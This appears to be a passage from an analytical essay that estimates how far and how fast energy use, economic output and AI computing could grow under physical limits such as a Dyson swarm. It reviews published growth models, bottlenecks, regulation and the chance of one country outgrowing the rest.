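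A commenter objected that building a Dyson sphere would itself expand the economy far more than fivefold. In a chained index of real GDP, the effect of producing more of a good depends on its share of spending. If energy kept a 10% share while its quantity rose 850,000-fold, it would raise real GDP only 3.9-fold. With a 12% share, the increase would be just over fivefold, and with 5% it would be twofold. But the builders would also need collectors, factories and robots, which count as investment. If these made up half of all spending and grew as fast as the power supply, they alone would raise real GDP about 900-fold. The commenter is therefore probably right, unless the machines' prices fell so quickly that they remained a small share of spending.

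### How much growth is left

The table shows how much v, the value produced per unit of energy, could grow under different limits. The computing rows are calculated from today's chips, assuming that value rises in proportion to the number of operations. The number of doublings is also the number of years that v could keep doubling every year.

| Limit | Growth in v | Doublings | Years at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
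| Physical share of the economy falls from 50% to 25% | 2-fold | 1 | 35 |
| Physical share falls from 50% to 1% | 50-fold | 5.6 | 200 |
| Chips reach the Landauer limit | 10^6 | 20 | 700 |
| Chips reach the limit in the coldest swarm | 10^8 | 27 | 930 |
| Reversible computer with Mercury's mass, at Lloyd's limit | 3 × 10^33 | 111 | 3,900 |

Better software and designs could raise the figures in the computing rows, though nobody knows by how much. Even so, the third row makes Murphy's estimate of less than a century look too pessimistic for an economy that is mostly computing. No known technology could approach the physical limit in the last row, so a more reasonable guess is that 2% growth could last from a few centuries to perhaps two thousand years. An economy that doubled every year would grow by the same amount in decades.

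Murphy, Hanson, Smith and Karnofsky all expect growth to end eventually. They disagree about whether scarce energy, a shortage of new ideas or satisfied desires will end it, and so about how long it can last. Caplan's position requires people to keep finding new arrangements of the same matter and energy that they value far more than the previous ones. Physics does not rule this out for the next few thousand years, but a couple of centuries of growth, most of it alongside rising energy use, are weak evidence that it will happen.

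## What the ceiling implies for forecasts of economic takeoff

Some models of economic growth predict a takeoff once machines can do all the work that people now do. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines "explosive growth" as growth of more than 30% a year in the world's output. At 30% a year, output doubles every 2.6 years. If energy use grew at the same rate, it would reach 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs in about 16 years and the Sun's whole output in a little under 120. The ceiling therefore leaves room for about a century of explosive growth, if most energy use moves off Earth early.

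### Why replacing workers would speed up growth

In today's economy, buying more and more machines brings diminishing returns, because people have to operate them. Davidson's example is laptops. The first ones make workers more productive, but eventually nobody is left to use another. If machines could also do the workers' jobs, an economy could double its machines and its labour together, and its output would double too:

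Y = AK

In the equation Y = AK, Y is annual output, K is the stock of machines, including robots and computers, and A is the output from each unit of machinery. If owners reinvest a share s of output and little wears out, K grows at the rate sA. This is ordinary exponential growth, like that of solar collectors that take a fixed time to capture as much energy as was used to build them.

New ideas can make growth accelerate. Two factories need twice as many machines as one, but both can use the same solar panel design. An economy that doubles its factories and also improves its designs therefore more than doubles its output. Economists call this increasing returns. A larger economy can also pay for more research, so its growth rate rises as it gets bigger.

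Davidson argues that a similar feedback loop operated for most of history, when more output fed more people and more people had more ideas. After about 1880, families in richer countries had fewer children as incomes rose, which broke the loop. Income per person in the leading economies has since grown steadily at about 2% a year. AI could restore the loop, because an economy can use its output to build more AI systems, as it once used food to support more people.

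The historical evidence for this is suggestive but thin. Davidson cites the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that were cut off from one another about 10,000 years ago. Ranking the regions by initial population gives the same order as ranking them by level of technology in 1500. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 120, but Eurasia, the most populous region, may also have had better plants and animals to domesticate.

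New ideas are also getting harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, include this in their model by writing output as AK^β. They take an estimate that a 1% increase in research effort eventually raises A by about 0.32%. Growth then accelerates if

β + 0.32 > 1

so β must exceed 0.68. If an economy can simply copy its factories, robots included, β is 1 and the condition holds easily.

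Erdil and Besiroglu also show that explosive growth is possible without any new ideas. In their second model, growth exceeds 30% a year if the economy saves 20% of its output and the hardware to replace one worker costs $15,000. They base that cost on an estimate of how much computing the human brain does. A tenfold higher estimate, which they consider possible, would raise the cost to $150,000, and the economy would then have to save all its output. They expect cheaper hardware to ease this problem over time.

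One estimate puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Davidson's main report gives more than 10%, and an appendix gives about 30%. Davidson gets the 10% by multiplying two probabilities, just over 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives by 2100 and just over a third that explosive growth follows. Anyone who now considers such AI almost certain this century would start from the one-third figure. In a survey Davidson cites, every economic expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100, but nobody had asked them to consider advanced AI.

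### The hyperbolic equation and its infinity

The simplest equation for accelerating growth is

dY/dt = kY^(1+ε)

The growth rate is kY^ε, so ε measures how strongly growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. If ε is zero, growth is exponential. If ε is positive and growth starts at a rate g₀, the solution is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − εg₀t)^(1/ε)

In this hyperbolic growth, the denominator reaches zero, and output reaches infinity, at time 1/(εg₀). With ε = 1 and growth starting at 3% a year, that takes 33 years.

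In 1960, fifteen years before von Hoerner's similar forecast, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population. Apparently as a joke, they gave the date when the curve would reach infinity as Friday 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) mentioned the forecast a month before that date, which has now passed.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted the same kind of equation to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, adding random shocks for events such as plagues and wars. In the fitted model, infinite output is almost certain and arrives in about 2047, give or take 16 years, though he had hoped the randomness would make it avoidable. But output since 1990 has grown more slowly than the model predicts. Davidson notes that such models implied growth of about 7% a year when he wrote, while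 the actual rate over the previous two decades was about 3.5%. Correcting for this delays his own forecast of explosive growth by about 40 years.

Physical limits would stop Roodman's curve for economic output before 2047. On that curve, output would reach $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, about 400 times its 2019 level, and grow another 62-fold in the next eleven months. If energy use rose in proportion, it would exceed the Sun's total power output about 35 seconds before the curve reached infinity, which is less than the roughly three minutes sunlight takes to reach even Mercury.

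The equation would fail well before those last seconds. About a month before the infinity, after 15 of the 44 doublings, output would be doubling every ten days, which is about the fastest Binder's solar power system could grow. If the doubling time stayed at ten days, the other 29 doublings would take nearly ten months, and the swarm would be complete in the autumn of 2047. A speed limit and a ceiling remove the infinity but delay the end of the growth by less than a year, so the infinity is a poor reason to reject the forecast. The slow growth since 1990 is a better reason, because it suggests that the feedback loop is not working at present.

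Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, attributes the infinity to the equation's assumption that each improvement immediately contributes to the next. Any real feedback loop takes time to complete a cycle, which Ord calls the generation time. A finite number of steps, each adding a finite amount, can never reach infinity, so generation times would have to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of their own computers in two years, then again in one year, then in six months, and so on, reaching infinite speed after four years.

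Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to come close to zero. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while generation times were falling, become a very fast exponential once they could fall no further, and then level off at a ceiling. He is writing about AI research, but the reasoning applies even more clearly to a swarm, whose generation time includes mining, manufacturing and moving material through space.

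Newer models still produce infinities. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), accumulating data allows more automation and saved output becomes capital, so data and output reach infinity in a finite time. Like the older results, this shows that the feedback accelerates growth, but we need physical limits to say where growth would stop.

### How the doubling time sets the date

Suppose energy use starts at today's level and doubles in the first year, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings until it reaches a floor of ten days. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. The doubling time reaches the floor after 18 doublings and 5.9 years. Matching the Sun's output then takes another 26 doublings, or 260 days, for a total of 6.6 years.

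The table compares this with steady annual doubling and with the same acceleration stopped at a floor of 100 days.

| Ceiling | Steady annual doubling (years) | Accelerating, 100-day floor (years) | Accelerating, ten-day floor (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs | 5.9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 13 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| 1% of the Sun's output | 37 | 13 | 6.4 |
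| The Sun's whole output | 44 | 15 | 6.6 |

All three cases reach the same ceiling, but at dates that differ by decades. In the case with a ten-day doubling time, a ceiling a thousand times lower would end the growth only about 100 days sooner. If the machines needed to start the process arrived ten years late, every date would be ten years later. Forecasters can use the ceiling to estimate how far a takeoff could go, but they need to know the speed limits and bottlenecks to estimate when it would get there.

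In the ten-day case, the builders would have to make half of all the collectors in the last ten days. The heat that rules out the 31-year plan for Mercury would rule this out too, unless the collectors were extremely light or the material came from many small bodies. A forecast that is right about the first 35 doublings might therefore still be wrong by decades about the last few.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, forecast more modestly that AI could raise the growth of electricity use from 3% to 15% a year. They write that this would collapse several millennia of expansion into decades. That overstates the effect, because growing at 15% instead of 3% shortens the time needed to reach any given level by a factor of slightly less than five. If all energy use grew by 15% a year, it would match the sunlight reaching Earth in about 65 years. It would match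 the Sun's total output in about 220 years, compared with about 1,030 years at 3%.

### How far AI computing could grow

Energy is only one limit on AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that "effective compute" could grow by about 23 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth and another 9 with the Sun's whole output, or 32 in total. Effective compute is the amount of computing adjusted for how efficiently software uses it.

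| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | Comparison with human learning |
| Better chips | 6 | Landauer limit |
| More chips, powered from Earth | 5 | AI's share of electricity, and sunlight on Earth |
| More chips, powered by the whole Sun | 9 more | Sun's output compared with Earth's share |

The software estimate is the largest and the least certain. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 calculations, but Davidson and colleagues assume that the first AI to match top human experts will take 10^29 to train. Closing that gap would provide a gain of 5 orders of magnitude. They expect better data and better algorithms than the brain's to add another 4 to 10, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. They give the figure as 13 in their summary but use 12 in their totals.

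The chip estimate compares today's chips, at about 10^13 calculations per joule, with the Landauer limit. Forethought assumes that one low-precision calculation erases about ten bits, which leaves room for 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement in efficiency, rounded down to six. Scharf and Witkowski's figure of a thousand bit operations per calculation would leave about 4.5.

The estimate for chip production starts from AI's share of the world's electricity, which Forethought put at 0.1–0.3%. That share could grow a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could multiply the energy supply by about 3,000. Together these increases would give AI 300,000 times as much power, just over five orders of magnitude. But 3,000 times present energy use is half the sunlight Earth absorbs. Covering all the land with Binder's solar film would supply only about 300 times present use, so the factor of 3,000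 is probably ten times too high.

This error does not affect the total for the whole Sun. The middle-case swarm described earlier would supply five trillion times present energy use. If AI's share of that energy also grew a hundredfold, AI would have nearly 15 orders of magnitude more power than today, slightly more than the 14 that Davidson and colleagues allow.

About 20 of the 32 orders of magnitude come from software, chips and a larger share of energy going to AI, so they need no increase in the world's energy supply. AI could therefore improve enormously before anyone built a swarm. Forethought calls its calculation a "rough research note", and the software figure in particular could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

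The 32 orders of magnitude of room for growth equal about 106 doublings. When Davidson and colleagues wrote, effective compute was growing about tenfold a year, which would use up that room in 32 years. They suggest that the fastest conceivable rate is a doubling every day or so, which would use it up in about three and a half months. They base this rate on software changes that developers can test within a day and on how fast fruit flies multiply. This evidence is much weaker than their evidence for how much room there is.

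They also estimate whether progress would keep accelerating after full automation, ignoring obstacles such as regulation and war. They give odds of about 50% if only software improves, 75% if chip design improves too, and 90% if machines also build the chips. Only the last case needs the Sun's energy, and it has the longest delays and the slowest start because a new chip factory takes years to build.

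### Whether anyone could build the machines that fast

Forecasts that a swarm will soon follow advanced AI usually depend on two claims. The first is that AI will improve very quickly once it can do AI research by itself. The second is that enough capable AI workers could then develop almost any technology within a few years. In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Denain and Ho find the first claim quite plausible. They point out that many people have estimated how good AI might become, but almost nobody has examined the second claim by estimating how hard a technology such as a Dyson sphere would be to build.

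Denain and Ho propose that researchers choose a specific technology, state how many AI workers there are and what they can do, and then estimate how long developing it would take. The only public example they know of is Binder's work on solar power. Armstrong and Sandberg described a way to build a swarm but did not say what kind of AI would build it or how long the design work would take.

Denain and Ho answer the objection that nobody can predict engineering so far ahead with the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian rocket pioneer. In 1903 he calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. They admit that they chose successful examples. The case also illustrates their complaint, because Tsiolkovsky's equation showed that spaceflight was possible but not how long it would take.

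For a swarm, this missing estimate matters more than any error in the ceiling. The ten-day case starts with machines that can already double their energy supply in a year. Any time spent inventing, testing and repairing those machines adds to the 6.6 years. AI workers could shorten the design work, but they would still have to wait for physical tests, such as how long a collector survives near the Sun.

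### Bottlenecks and diminishing returns

A bottleneck could stop growth even if most of the technology worked. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how far output could rise before the tasks left to people, the limit that Jones and Tonetti describe, held it back. If a fraction f of tasks still needs people and the automated tasks become practically free, output rises by a factor of

f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number that measures how poorly one task can substitute for another. With a tenth of tasks left to people and ρ = −1, output rises a hundredfold. With no substitution at all, it rises only tenfold.

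A hundredfold rise within fifteen years would average about 36% a year, which counts as explosive growth, but it is fewer than seven doublings. Partial automation could therefore produce explosive growth that stopped more than 37 doublings short of the Sun's output. Davidson replies that firms would have enormous incentives to automate the remaining tasks or reorganise work to avoid them. He thinks it is less than 50% likely that some bottleneck prevents 30% growth, though he says he has spent little time on the question.

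Skilled labour may be one such bottleneck. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt conclude that a shortage of it will limit how many AI chips the world can make by 2034. Better AI might relieve that shortage, and Forethought expects AI to direct human workers, making them more productive, before robots replace them. But the AI that is supposed to speed up chipmaking can't run until its chips are made, so the shortage could still delay the start.

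Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects to the growth models themselves. Their forecasts change completely if returns fall slightly below or rise slightly above a critical value. The hyperbolic equation shows how much this matters. If energy use starts by doubling annually, the time it takes to grow by a factor M is

t = (1 − M^(−ε)) / (εg₀)

where g₀ is 0.693 per year. Setting M to 1.9 × 10^13 gives the time to match the Sun's output:

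| ε | Years to match the Sun's output |
|---|---|
| −0.1 (slightly diminishing returns) | 290 |
| 0 (constant returns) | 44 |
| +0.1 (slightly increasing returns) | 14 |

No fully automated economy exists, so nobody can measure its returns. Even for today's economy, estimates of returns are too uncertain to show whether ε would be slightly above or below zero. The objection is therefore strong against anyone who gives a confident date, but weaker against the claim that growth could reach the ceiling at all, since growth reaches it in all three rows.

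Early data on a takeoff might not show whether growth is hyperbolic. Ord points out that growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the next looks like the start of a hyperbola, but the same pattern can continue without ever reaching infinity.

### Weak demand, regulation and choice

The Foundation for American Innovation also argues that production needs consumers. If the owners of machines spent all their income on more machines, output would run far ahead of consumption and profits would collapse, leaving the industrial equivalent of China's empty "ghost cities". The foundation expects AI to speed up growth for a while but doubts that 30% a year could last.

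Erdil and Besiroglu have a good reply for the early stages. In most countries, raising everyone to the living standard of the richest residents would increase output by orders of magnitude. If ten billion people each used a million watts, about 400 times today's average, total energy use would be 10^16 watts, nine doublings above the present level.

Ordinary consumption would not create enough demand for the other 35 doublings. The middle-case swarm would provide each of those ten billion people with about 10^16 watts, some 500 times what all of humanity uses today. Somebody would have to want that energy for vast computations, for launching probes to other galaxies, or for keeping up with a rival. Such motives are possible, but nobody has used a growth model to show that they would be strong enough. Weak demand is therefore a better reason to doubt that a swarm would be completed than to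 doubt that a takeoff would start.

Governments could also slow or stop growth. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because AI would be so valuable and countries would fear falling behind. They compare such regulation to nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect, and cite Britain's attempt to keep its industrial machinery secret by banning exports and the emigration of skilled workers. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and the government gave up in the 1840s.

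The British bans failed because machines and blueprints were easy to hide, but mines and launch sites large enough to build a swarm would not be. Governments could agree to limit such projects and check that others complied, although they might still break the agreement. Even a partial limit could have a large effect. Capping growth in energy use at 30% a year would lengthen the ten-day case from 6.6 years to nearly 120. Ord mentions similar measures for AI, including monthly limits on how fast its capabilities grow and enforced pauses.

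### Whether the first builder could outgrow everyone else

Rivalry is one of the main reasons to expect fast growth, because an early lead might become permanent. Davidson examines this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant, but under hyperbolic growth the larger one has a higher growth rate, so the ratio increases. Suppose two economies start with 60% and 40% of world output, and each one's growth rate is proportional to its output (ε = 1). In the model, the smaller economy has only tripled by the time the larger one's output becomes infinite.

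This calculation assumes the two economies don't trade with or copy each other. Davidson thinks a country or alliance with more than half of world output could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He expects that to be difficult because most of the world's factories and workers are outside any one country, and AI companies would earn more by selling to them. RAND describes a similar view, in which rivals invest and imitate until early advantages erode. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks and spying would almost stop once AI systems, rather than people, held the important secrets.

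Davidson suggests that a country could also win by using a temporary lead to claim most of the solar system's energy. Normally, countries that fall behind can catch up when the leader runs out of new technology to discover. But if the leader's collectors already caught nearly all the sunlight, little would be left for anyone else.

The size of the advantage depends mostly on the doubling time. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, but six months behind. With steady annual doubling, the leader would have 1.4 times as much power. In the ten-day case, the leader would have about 300,000 times as much on the day it matched the Sun's output. If the rival were ten days behind instead, the leader would have twice as much.

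Davidson responds to the fear of a single winner by arguing that other countries would see this coming and start claiming sunlight themselves. A country with 60% of the world economy might then get only about 60% of the new resources. He leaves open whether space is winner-takes-all. The ten-day case gives rivals some time to respond, because a six-month lead is worth a factor of only 1.4 for the first three years. The leader's energy use would take more than five and a half years to match what Earth receives from the Sun. After that, rivals a few months behind would find it almost impossible to catch up.
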